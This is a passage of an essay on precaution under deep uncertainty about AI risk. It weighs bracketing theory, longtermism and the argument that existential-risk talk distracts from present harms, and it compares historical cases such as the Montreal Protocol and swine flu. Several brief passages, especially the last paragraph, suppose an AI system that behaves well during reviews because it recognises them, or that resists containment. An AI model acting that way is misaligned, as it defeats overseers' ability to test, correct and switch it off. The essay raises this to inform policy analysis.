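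We can repair the example by starting the range at 20 per cent instead of 30, because the malaria gift might then be better for the future as well as worse. The slip doesn't damage the theory, but it shows how demanding its condition is. We can set the future aside only if we can't say whether an act would help or harm it, and not merely because we don't know how much harm it would do.

### Rankings that go round in a circle

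Both kinds of bracketing can produce circular rankings, because we may set aside different beneficiaries in different comparisons. Kollin and colleagues give an example with three options, two beneficiaries and two possible states of the world whose probabilities we know nothing about.

| Option | First person, in either state | Second person, in state 1 | Second person, in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
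| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

We can't say whether A or B is better for the second person, so we consider only the first person and choose A. We choose B over C for the same reason. But we know that C is better than A for the second person by 8 or 10, which outweighs the first person's loss of 2, so we choose C over A. The ranking is therefore circular.

A trader might exploit this. Suppose we hold A, and the trader offers to swap it for a slightly worse version, A-minus. If we refuse, the trader will offer B, and if we refuse that, C. Planning backwards, we would take C over A at the last step, so we would take B over C at the step before. Our choice now is therefore between A-minus and B, and we prefer A-minus for the same reason that we prefer A to B. We end up with A-minus, although we could have kept A by refusing every offer.

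Kollin and colleagues reply that such a ranking is about which option to choose, not necessarily which is better. For a single choice among A, B and C, they suggest a rule that permits all three. For a series of choices, they first rule out any plan that requires choosing an option with a lower expected value across the whole range of probabilities. This eliminates A-minus, because we could reach C, which is always better. Bracketing then favours B over C. The trader can no longer exploit us, but we sometimes have to depart from the original ranking, which placed A-minus above B.

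This is a reasonable defence against the trader, but Kollin and colleagues admit that their method may not always recommend gathering information when it seems we should. What we learn might require us to consider consequences we had set aside. This limitation is serious for decisions about AI. Research into the dangers would aim to make us less clueless about them, so a person can't yet use bracketing to argue against that research.

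### Results that depend on how we group things

Bracketing requires a list of beneficiaries, but it is unclear what should be on it. Listing people causes a problem, because our acts affect who will exist. One group might contain the happy people who will exist only if we regulate AI, and another those who will exist only if we don't. Regulating is better for the first group and worse for the second, so bracketing may not settle the choice. Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time might work better. We often can't say whether a distant region will contain happier people if we regulate, so we set it aside and choose by the effects on the near future. But regions of space seem to matter morally only as places where people live.

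Dividing the same beneficiaries between decision-makers can also change the decision. Suppose the two towns in the earlier example are in different counties, and plan A saves one person for certain in each county. Each county's official can't say which plan is better for the town there, so both officials set the towns aside and choose plan A. Someone responsible for both counties would choose plan B, which saves 20 people instead of 12. Kollin and colleagues present a case with this structure and defend the result, arguing that the two towns together provide a strong reason that neither provides alone. The defence seems right, but it means a narrow view of one's responsibilities can lead to a bad decision.

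In 2026 the same problem arose for an extension of the theory that sets aside whole moral views instead of beneficiaries. Suppose an engineer finds a dangerous flaw in a product and must choose between telling the press and reporting it internally. If the engineer treats virtue ethics as one view and a slightly partial concern for consequences as another, bracketing permits both choices. If she divides each of these into two more specific views, with the same total weights, bracketing permits only one choice. One proposed solution is to accept a verdict only if it holds under every reasonable way of dividing the views. This would still rule out obviously cruel acts, but it would settle fewer questions and might not support the general preference for near-term causes.

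### Applying bracketing to AI

Kollin and colleagues use their theory to argue against longtermism, roughly the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future. They argue that we are usually more clueless about distant consequences than about near ones, so we should set the distant ones aside and focus on the near term.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill considered a similar challenge in 2021. They doubted that any plausible range of probabilities would undo the case for longtermism. In a passage quoted by Kollin and colleagues, they said they did not think a reasonable range would include any probability assignment on which efforts to reduce AI risk "save only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation". They added that this was less clear than the same claim about a single best estimate.

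Saving 0.001 lives per $100 means spending $100,000 per life. If malaria nets save a life for $4,000, they save 0.025 lives per $100, or 25 times as many. Even if Greaves and MacAskill are right that the range excludes 0.001, it could still include values below 0.025. They may think the bottom of the range is much higher, but to show that AI work is better than nets at every probability, they would need to defend a minimum above 0.025.

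Kollin and colleagues call their confidence unjustified. We may know that human extinction would be terrible without knowing whether a given measure makes it more or less likely. They also point out that we can probably affect the future in ways nobody has thought of, and argue that this unawareness should widen our range of probabilities.

Friederich gives examples of efforts that could backfire. A company might try to make AI safe by staying ahead of less careful rivals, and so bring about advanced AI before anyone knows how to control it. Drawing attention to a danger can also give malicious people ideas. He finds it surprisingly hard to think of measures against existential dangers that could not backfire, though he allows that some may exist. He also accepts that focusing on the long term is at least defensible if the danger of extinction is unusually high now, or if AI might lock in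 society's values for a very long time.

His objection is strong against racing ahead in order to be safe, because it is easy to see how a race might make AI more dangerous. Other measures need to be examined separately. By his own distinction, a feared side effect must be fairly regular to count as a reason for complex cluelessness. The mere possibility that better security at an AI company could lead to disaster doesn't meet that standard, since worse security could do so too, and in more obvious ways. Researchers could also study the side effects of audits or reporting duties one at a time, as GiveWell did with the nets.

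Bracketing, like the premise that the unknown gives no reason to act, applies to hopes as well as fears, so someone who uses it to dismiss long-run dangers can't cite long-run benefits as a reason to hurry. Bracketing doesn't favour inaction as such, unlike Bewley's rule of staying with the status quo. In Mogensen's example, it supports giving money to the malaria charity.

### Harm to people who are already alive

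Much of the debate about longtermism concerns people who will live centuries from now, but several of the estimates discussed earlier were about the next ten years. At present death rates, more than 7 billion of the people now alive should still be alive in ten years. A disaster that wiped out humanity then would kill them, so it matters even if we set aside future generations.

A measure that lowered the chance of such a disaster by one in 100,000 would save, on average, more than 70,000 people now alive. Saving as many with malaria nets, at $4,000 per life, would cost about $300 million. So someone who cares only about people now alive could have good reason to pay for the measure, if it had that effect.

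Bracketing may set this danger aside, because Kollin and colleagues exclude consequences we are clueless about, and we can be clueless about the next ten years too. Suppose a measure would make people worse off by 1 unit today, and a disaster in ten years would make them worse off by 100. Kollin and colleagues allow short stretches of a person's life to count as separate beneficiaries, so we can consider people today separately from the same people in ten years. Whether bracketing favors the measure then depends on what we know about its effect on the chance of disaster.

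| Effect on the chance of disaster | Value to people in ten years | Value after the cost of 1 | Top-down bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 2 to 10 percentage points | 2 to 10 | 1 to 9 | Adopt |
| Lowers it by 0 to 10 points | 0 to 10 | −1 to 9 | No verdict |
| Anything from lowering it by 10 points to raising it by 5 | −5 to 10 | −6 to 9 | Reject |

If we know that the measure would lower the danger by at least 2 points, we should adopt it. If we know only that it would not raise the danger, the cost today counts against it and the possible benefit in its favour, so bracketing doesn't settle whether to adopt it. If we don't know whether it would raise or lower the danger, we set the danger aside and reject the measure because of its cost.

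The last case is probably the best argument for inaction on the ground that nobody can know the outcome. It doesn't assume that the danger is small, and it gives a reason to count a measure's immediate drawbacks and leave out its later effects. But it works only if we can't say even whether the measure would help. Many people who say that nobody can predict AI have argued only that nobody knows how large the danger is, which is not enough.

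The result also has two weaknesses. First, it depends on dividing people's lives into stages. If we count each person's whole life as one beneficiary, we can't separate the measure's burden from the danger, and bracketing gives no verdict. Second, the result is the same however large the disaster is. If the disaster caused a loss of 100,000 instead of 100, we would still reject the measure to avoid its burden of 1, even though it might prevent a loss of up to 10,000. The measure might also add a loss of up to 5,000, so adopting it is not obviously right either, but it is odd to let a burden of 1 settle the question.

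### The claim that long-run worries distract from present harms

Richards and colleagues made another argument for attending to the present, which is that talk of extinction uses up limited attention. The editors of *Nature* made a similar argument in 2023, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises their editorial.

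AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* makes a careful case for attending to present harms. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems, says it takes long-term dangers seriously and accepts that work on present harms and work on future ones could in theory support each other. But it thinks this stops being true when people multiply even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future lives, because no present harm, however serious, can then count for as much. It also objects that such calculations leave no room for human rights, and that they suit AI companies, which can fund research into distant dangers without changing how they make money.

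This is a good objection to letting the far future override everything else. It doesn't apply to the case for protecting people now alive, which involves 8 billion lives, not an infinite number. AlgorithmWatch also makes its own long-run argument, that human rights violations can weaken democracy and leave societies unable to cooperate against existential dangers. It considers this path to collapse about as plausible as one through AI that pursues the wrong goals. That may be right, but it is a forecast about unprecedented events, so doubts about such forecasts apply to it too.

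Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument in steps. Its proponents claim that discussing existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn attention to future dangers, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI. If it does these things, they argue, it distracts from the harm AI does now.

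Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for these claims. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives in many industries had influence before anyone discussed extinction from AI, and they usually played down dangers. Companies still respond to present failures, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator whose pictures were biased and historically inaccurate. In California, Governor Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk.

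These examples show that politicians and companies have not abandoned present harms, but nobody can directly observe how much more attention those harms would have received without the debate about extinction. California's legislature spent part of 2024 on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and could have spent that time on something else. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some distraction, though not necessarily much. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so a sceptical reader may want to check their examples.

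### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

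Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. They considered immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, more likely than existential ones and about as serious if they happened. Reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's ability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and by 0.25 points in June.

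If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should have made people less concerned about immediate harms. The results were mixed:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Clear after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them, February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause them, June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
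| Likelihood, May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they happen, May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| Impact if they happen, June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The drop of 0.42 points in May is the best evidence of distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But it did not recur in June, when the experiment was larger. Judging from the published June figures, the true change was probably between a drop of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely, at least among Americans. Most of the other changes were increases. Reading that AI might destroy humanity seems to make some people think it is more capable of lesser harms too.

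In a University of Zurich news release, Gilardi said that public debate should not be "either-or". The experiments support this for ordinary people's concern, but they measured opinions straight after people had read a few headlines. The original complaint was mainly about laws, money and researchers' time, and lawmakers cannot address two dangers at once as easily as a person can worry about both.

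### Measures that serve both concerns, and measures that compete

Some measures help with both present and future harms. If companies have to report serious incidents, regulators can learn when a model has given dangerous medical advice or deceived its operators. Auditors with access to a company's systems can test them for discrimination and for attempts to avoid oversight. Whistleblower protections help employees who discover a privacy breach or think a model is unsafe. A government can adopt these measures without first deciding which kind of harm matters more.

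Other measures do compete. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and offensive material from training data. This may reduce discrimination, but on some views of existential risk it would do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Conversely, a law that covers only the largest models may leave out a small program that unfairly rejects job applicants. Newsom made a similar complaint about the bill he vetoed.

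Money and staff can also be scarce. AlgorithmWatch cites $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research, but the donors might otherwise have spent it on malaria nets rather than on work addressing AI's present harms. The conflict is clearer inside a public agency with a fixed budget. If it has ten testers, those looking for signs of dangerous autonomy can't also check systems that decide who receives welfare payments. But the first tester on a neglected problem will usually find more than the tenth on a familiar one, so the agency has good reason to assign some testers to each.

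## Comparing with past risks that nobody could assess

We can't learn much about precautions from Cowen's examples of fire and the printing press, because nobody had the power to decide whether the world should have either. The table compares seven more useful cases, in which scientists or officials feared a specific harm and had to choose what to do without knowing how likely it was. People handled the first four fairly well, or were at least lucky, and the last three went badly.

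| Case | What was unknown | What was known | What people did | How they revised it | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere, 1942–1946 | How readily nitrogen nuclei fuse | How hot air loses energy | Calculated, then tested the bomb | Repeated the calculation in 1946 and 1979 | No ignition |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976 | Whether altered bacteria could spread disease | Which experiments looked most dangerous | Paused those, then set safety rules | Relaxed the rules from 1978 | No known outbreak |
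| Apollo crews, 1969–1971 | Whether the Moon had microbes | Its surface was airless and dry | Isolated crews and samples | Ended quarantine before Apollo 15 | No microbes, but a leaky quarantine |
| Ozone layer, 1987 | What caused the ozone hole | Chlorine from certain gases destroys ozone | Agreed to halve the main gases | Moved to a full phase-out in 1990 | Slow recovery |
| BSE, 1986–1996 | Whether it could infect people | It spread through cattle feed | Restricted feed and offal, called beef safe | Admitted a probable link in 1996 | 178 deaths in Britain |
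| Swine flu, 1976 | Whether the virus would spread | It resembled the 1918 virus | Vaccinated 40 million people | Stopped after nerve disease appeared | No epidemic |
| Encryption, 1990s | How much it would help criminals | Foreigners could write it too | Restricted exports | Lifted most limits in 2000 | Weak encryption lasted for years |

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would create unprecedented heat on Earth, which might make nuclei in the surrounding air fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction would spread around the planet. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than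 to risk ending humanity. Further calculations convinced Teller and the others that the reaction could not spread, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, but the physicists could assume the worst and check whether a fire would then spread. Such a fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains more energy from nuclear reactions than it loses. They understood the main loss well. Electrons in very hot air give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. In report LA-602, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they collided, and that the energy released stayed where it could heat more air. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6 to 1, at temperatures that only a far bigger bomb than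 any then planned could produce in enough air.

This method doesn't require a probability of disaster, although people have attached one to the story. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, repeats a 1959 magazine report that Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds of disaster were "slightly less" than one in three million. Nautilus, describing the same magazine article, says he wanted the odds to be below three in a million, a limit nine times as high. The comparison of gains and losses explains why the physicists were confident, which neither version of the story does.

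LA-602 is less reassuring than people sometimes think. Restricted Data, a blog on the history of nuclear weapons, dates it to August 1946, a year after the test, and the blog's author is not sure that the scientists had used the same reasoning beforehand. Konopinski and his colleagues also left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they wanted more work done because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore laboratory found that neither the air nor the oceans could burn. Igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

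Ord gives the scientists credit for checking but criticises how they did it. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb, and a handful of them decided on behalf of everyone. He suggests that a second team should have worked through the problem independently and a third should have made the strongest case against going ahead. The scientists turned out to be right about the atmosphere, but physicists with more experience and better data made the Castle Bravo error nine years later.

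The case shows that people can sometimes rule out a disaster without knowing everything relevant to it. But the physicists needed a tested theory to do so, and nobody yet has such a theory for advanced AI.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) pointed out that researchers had already put frog DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory, settle in people and give them cancer. But biologists had a good idea which experiments were the most worrying. Time's *Doomsday* lists those involving animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more poisonous or more resistant to drugs. Berg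 and colleagues asked scientists to put off these experiments until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards, but most other research could continue.

Many scientists protested the pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, joined by lawyers and others, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. They required stricter laboratory precautions for experiments presumed to be more dangerous, required weakened bacteria for the riskier work, and prohibited a few experiments.

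Researchers then tested the fears and found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. They also put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the DNA infected mice far less readily than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria.

Nobody has shown that the pause prevented any harm, so a sceptic can call the episode a false alarm. But it delayed only a few kinds of experiment, for months, and the NIH dropped restrictions as the evidence came in. The people who asked for restraint were giving up their own experiments, and much of the field depended on public grants, which made the rules easy to enforce. AI companies compete for customers and investors, so a voluntary pause would be harder for them to keep.

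### The Apollo quarantine

Before the first Moon landing in July 1969, scientists thought it very unlikely that anything lived on the Moon, because the surface has no air or liquid water and is exposed to strong radiation. But they could not rule out microbes below the surface, and a harmful one might have spread on Earth without limit. NASA therefore isolated the Apollo 11 crew until three weeks after their time on the Moon and kept the rocks in a sealed laboratory in Houston, where staff exposed mice, birds, insects and plants to lunar dust and looked for signs of disease. They found none, and NASA stopped quarantining crews after Apollo 14, in 1971.

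The Apollo quarantine failed as a trial of containment. The capsule let in outside air and released its own on the way down, and a diver opened the hatch in the Pacific so that the crew could get out. NASA could have lifted the closed capsule onto a ship, but thought that too dangerous for the astronauts. In 2023 the historian Dagomar Degroot used NASA's records to show that seals and gloves in the laboratory failed and that staff came into contact with lunar material. Degroot concluded that the system would probably not have contained a dangerous microbe.

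Officials took a remote danger seriously when they quarantined the Apollo astronauts, and nobody fell ill. But nobody would have fallen ill without the quarantine either, so the outcome doesn't show that it was a good precaution. To judge a precaution, we have to ask what it would have done if the danger had been real, and the Apollo quarantine would have done very little. Similarly, if an AI company has a plan for containing a dangerous model and never suffers an accident, the lack of accidents is little evidence that the plan works unless someone has tried to break it.

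### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed to be safe refrigerants in 1930. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear signal for action to 1974, although some people think scientists missed important clues before then. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and break down in sunlight, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring, which nobody had predicted.

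Scientists still disagreed about the cause of this "ozone hole" when governments met in Montreal in September 1987. Some blamed chlorine, others the solar cycle or changes in the movement of air. The negotiators agreed to halve consumption of CFCs by the end of the century without waiting for an answer. They relied on the older and better-understood case against these chemicals. Within weeks, scientists who had flown instruments through the hole announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible.

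The original Montreal Protocol was too weak, since chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising under it. But the negotiators had planned for revision. The treaty requires governments to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and lets them tighten limits on gases it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, the kind of enforcement that Barrett and Dannenberg recommend. In their 2022 assessment, scientists expected ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

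The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for acting before the science is complete, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. No government saw refrigerants as a route to global dominance. Even so, some of the replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the protocol to reduce those too.

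### British beef and American vaccines

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", in November 1986. They soon worked out that cattle caught it from feed containing the remains of other animals, and the government banned such feed for cattle in 1988. Nobody knew whether people could catch BSE by eating beef. An expert working party under Richard Southwood reasoned from scrapie, a similar disease that had existed in sheep for more than two centuries with no sign of harming people. In February 1989 the working party reported that a danger to human health was most unlikely, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

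The government partly acted on the warning. Later in 1989 it banned brain, spinal cord and other suspect parts of cattle from human food, though slaughterhouses did not always comply. But in public it mostly repeated the reassurance. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and said that BSE was the most likely explanation. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied, because they believed what they were saying, but that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake.

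The number of deaths could have been much higher. The Scientific Alliance, which is generally critical of precaution, wrote in a commentary on Cambridge Network that some credible projections had been far worse. So the ban on offal may have saved many lives, although nobody was sure that it would save any. The British mistake was to treat a lack of evidence that beef was dangerous as evidence that it was safe, and then to make it embarrassing for officials to change their minds.

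The American government made roughly the opposite mistake in 1976. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill in January with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918–1919 pandemic, and experts knew that new strains had tended to cause a few cases late in one flu season and an epidemic in the next. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

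The 1976 decision to vaccinate Americans against swine flu was more reasonable than it looks now. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed tens of thousands of Americans and cost the economy $7 billion and $3.9 billion respectively. Assuming vaccination could prevent half of a loss like that of 1968, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile on economic grounds alone if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 per cent. The virus never returned, and by mid-December the authorities had received 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times as common among vaccinated people as among others, and the government suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid out $83 million in compensation.

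One member of the vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, which would have kept more options open. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues apparently discussed it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. Their concern was reasonable, because in 1957 the epidemic arrived early, when the authorities had used only about a quarter of the doses. But the government could have distributed the vaccine to the states in advance, or started with the people at greatest risk. It also had results from Britain, where researchers gave the virus to six volunteers and only four developed even minor symptoms. Such a small study could not rule out a pandemic, but it was a reason to consider going more slowly.

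People who argue for inaction can fairly cite this case, because the government acted on a danger that nobody could assess and the action killed people. But Hansen and Tickner doubt that it was clearly the wrong decision, even in hindsight. Being unable to assess the danger also didn't make inaction safe. If the virus had returned, storing the vaccine too long might have done far more harm than giving it too early.

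### Export controls on encryption

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it to hide their messages, but could not say how often this would happen or how much it would matter. Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the government restricted exports, proposed that encryption products include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software.

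Companies could generally export only programs with short keys, often 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one using the computers at a few institutions. Meanwhile, foreign companies could sell stronger products, since the mathematics was public. After several court cases and growing pressure from industry, the government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000, and strong encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But much software still supported the old short keys. In 2015 researchers discovered that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using them, and roughly a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable.

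A rule that officials can repeal may therefore still have lasting effects. The encryption export controls are the best of the seven cases for people who doubt that we can foresee what a measure will do, and the closest to current proposals for restricting open AI models, which people can copy as easily as encryption programs. But cryptographers correctly predicted at the time that the controls would weaken American products without keeping strong encryption from foreigners, so ignorance was not the main reason the controls failed. Lawmakers did better with bomb-making instructions on the internet. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the first draft of a 1995 bill would have made it a crime to distribute any such information online, but the final law covered only people who knowingly helped a crime.

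### Counting false alarms

We can learn nothing about how common failures of precaution are from finding two in seven cases. To study this more systematically, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for claims that a government had overreacted to a danger to health or the environment, and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation.

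They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had taken measures against a suspected danger, and if later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that it did not exist. (They borrowed this term from climate science, where it meant at least 67 per cent.) To judge the evidence, they consulted international scientific panels first, then national agencies, then the research literature. Their full list breaks down as follows:

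| Verdict | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never took any measures | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one danger risked increasing another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

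Swine flu is one of the four cases. In the second, the US government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that turned out not to matter in humans. In the third, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 in case a plant disease returned as severely as in 1970, which it did not. In the fourth, American regulators were long reluctant to approve irradiation to kill germs in food.

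Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions where they are warranted. Their audit is useful evidence against the claim that precaution usually proves unnecessary, since critics of regulation had supplied most of the examples and many did not hold up. The examples include ozone depletion and global warming, which some of those critics had called false alarms. But the audit cannot show that false alarms are as rare as "four out of 88" suggests. Only 32 of the cases involved a danger that proved either real or non-existent, and four of those, or one in eight, were false alarms. If every unsettled danger turned out not to exist, there could be as many as 36 false alarms.

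Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt to count but objects to how an earlier version of the audit classified cases. He argues that it called many highly uncertain dangers "real", for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or a doubtful statistical association as a cause. If that is right, some of the 28 belong in another category. The Scientific Alliance complains that "high confidence" rested on the researchers' own judgement, and that they left open questions it considers closed, such as the safety of genetically modified crops. It also wrongly says that they put the MMR vaccine among the open questions, when they list it as an alarm on which regulators never acted. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the whole list so that others could try.

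They also say that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. Their method can't establish this, because they searched for false alarms and applied a strict definition, whereas the European Environment Agency's earlier volume chose well-known hazards because governments had responded to them too late. BSE shows how much the result depends on the list. It appears in the earlier volume as an ignored warning and in the audit as an alleged false alarm on which "the jury is still out".

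### Innovations that never happened

The most serious objection to the audit is that it leaves out products that people never invented. To qualify as a false alarm, a product has to exist long enough for scientists to show that it is safe. If a rule discourages a company from developing a product, nobody can test it, so the loss isn't on any list. Technology Liberation Front's *The Precautionary Principle* (2022) argues more generally that if policy rests on fear of the worst case, "best-case scenarios will never come about".

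Food irradiation gives some idea of such losses, because the technology already existed. The Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating 10 per cent of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner respond that false alarms can also encourage innovation. For instance, the worry about saccharin helped makers of other sweeteners, and the swine flu programme left the country with a national system for monitoring disease. We can't tell whether these benefits were larger than the losses, because nobody knows what else the same money and effort would have produced.

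Caution about nuclear power may have done much more harm. Winter and Bullock write that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear energy would have prevented, and they blame regulation for making it expensive. Hansen and Tickner don't count nuclear power as a false alarm, and argue that American utilities were already abandoning it for economic reasons before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine, as borrowing became more expensive and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The two accounts are partly compatible, since regulation can add to the cost of a plant that high interest rates have already made expensive. Even if regulation deserves only a small part of the blame, the deaths it caused could outweigh the harm from all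 four of the audit's false alarms combined.

Excessive caution may do great harm that is hard to see. But critics of precaution can't assume the harm is great merely because nobody can measure it, since nobody can count the disasters that rules have prevented either.

### What the cases can and cannot show

In all seven cases, people could name what they feared and describe how it might come about, and they usually knew which activities would make it more likely. The biologists in 1974 could not estimate the chance of an epidemic, but they could tell an experiment with tumour viruses from most other work in their field. This counts against the inference that nobody can know anything relevant because nobody can know the outcome.

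The cases also show that governments had options besides banning something or leaving it alone. The biologists paused a few experiments, and the governments in Montreal began with a partial cut. Even where things went badly, a more limited measure was available. British ministers could have said that the danger seemed small but that they were not sure, and the American government could have vaccinated in stages. This is easier to see afterwards. Someone nearly always gave good advice at the time, and we tend to forget the dissenters who were wrong.

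Hindsight also affects which cases are selected. Famous episodes often have a clear ending, and there must be many others in which officials worried briefly, did nothing, and nothing happened. Counting those would favour inaction, if we could do it, but other missing cases would favour caution, especially those in which nobody thought of the danger in time. Like the record of harmless inventions, a list of past cases also could not include one that killed everybody.

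Few of the cases involved rival states racing for a large prize. The atomic bomb did, and Apollo did to a lesser degree, and in both, precautions had to fit the timetable. The Americans checked the danger to the atmosphere in secret and among themselves, and NASA opened the capsule at sea. Ord describes how the physicist Leo Szilard tried in early 1939 to persuade others to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his team in Paris published their results in March and April. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on nuclear fission, and a weapons project followed. The biologists' pause thirty-five years later held, but no government was relying on altered bacteria to win a war.

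Ord suggests treating the history of the atomic bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land". In 2022 he hoped that AI would not produce a similar arms race, because the world was not on the brink of total war and the new technologies were not weapons. The second difference looks smaller now that people such as Aschenbrenner treat AI as a weapon that America must have first.

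Finally, none of these dangers came from something that might resist correction. A microbe can spread faster than doctors can respond, but it doesn't work out what they are looking for. CFCs stay in the air for decades, but they behave the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them, so the governments that signed the Montreal Protocol could start with a weak agreement, review the measurements every few years and tighten the limits. The same approach would work for AI systems that people can still test, restrict and switch off, but not for a system that behaved well during each review because it had recognised the review. We can't estimate from past cases how likely such a system is.
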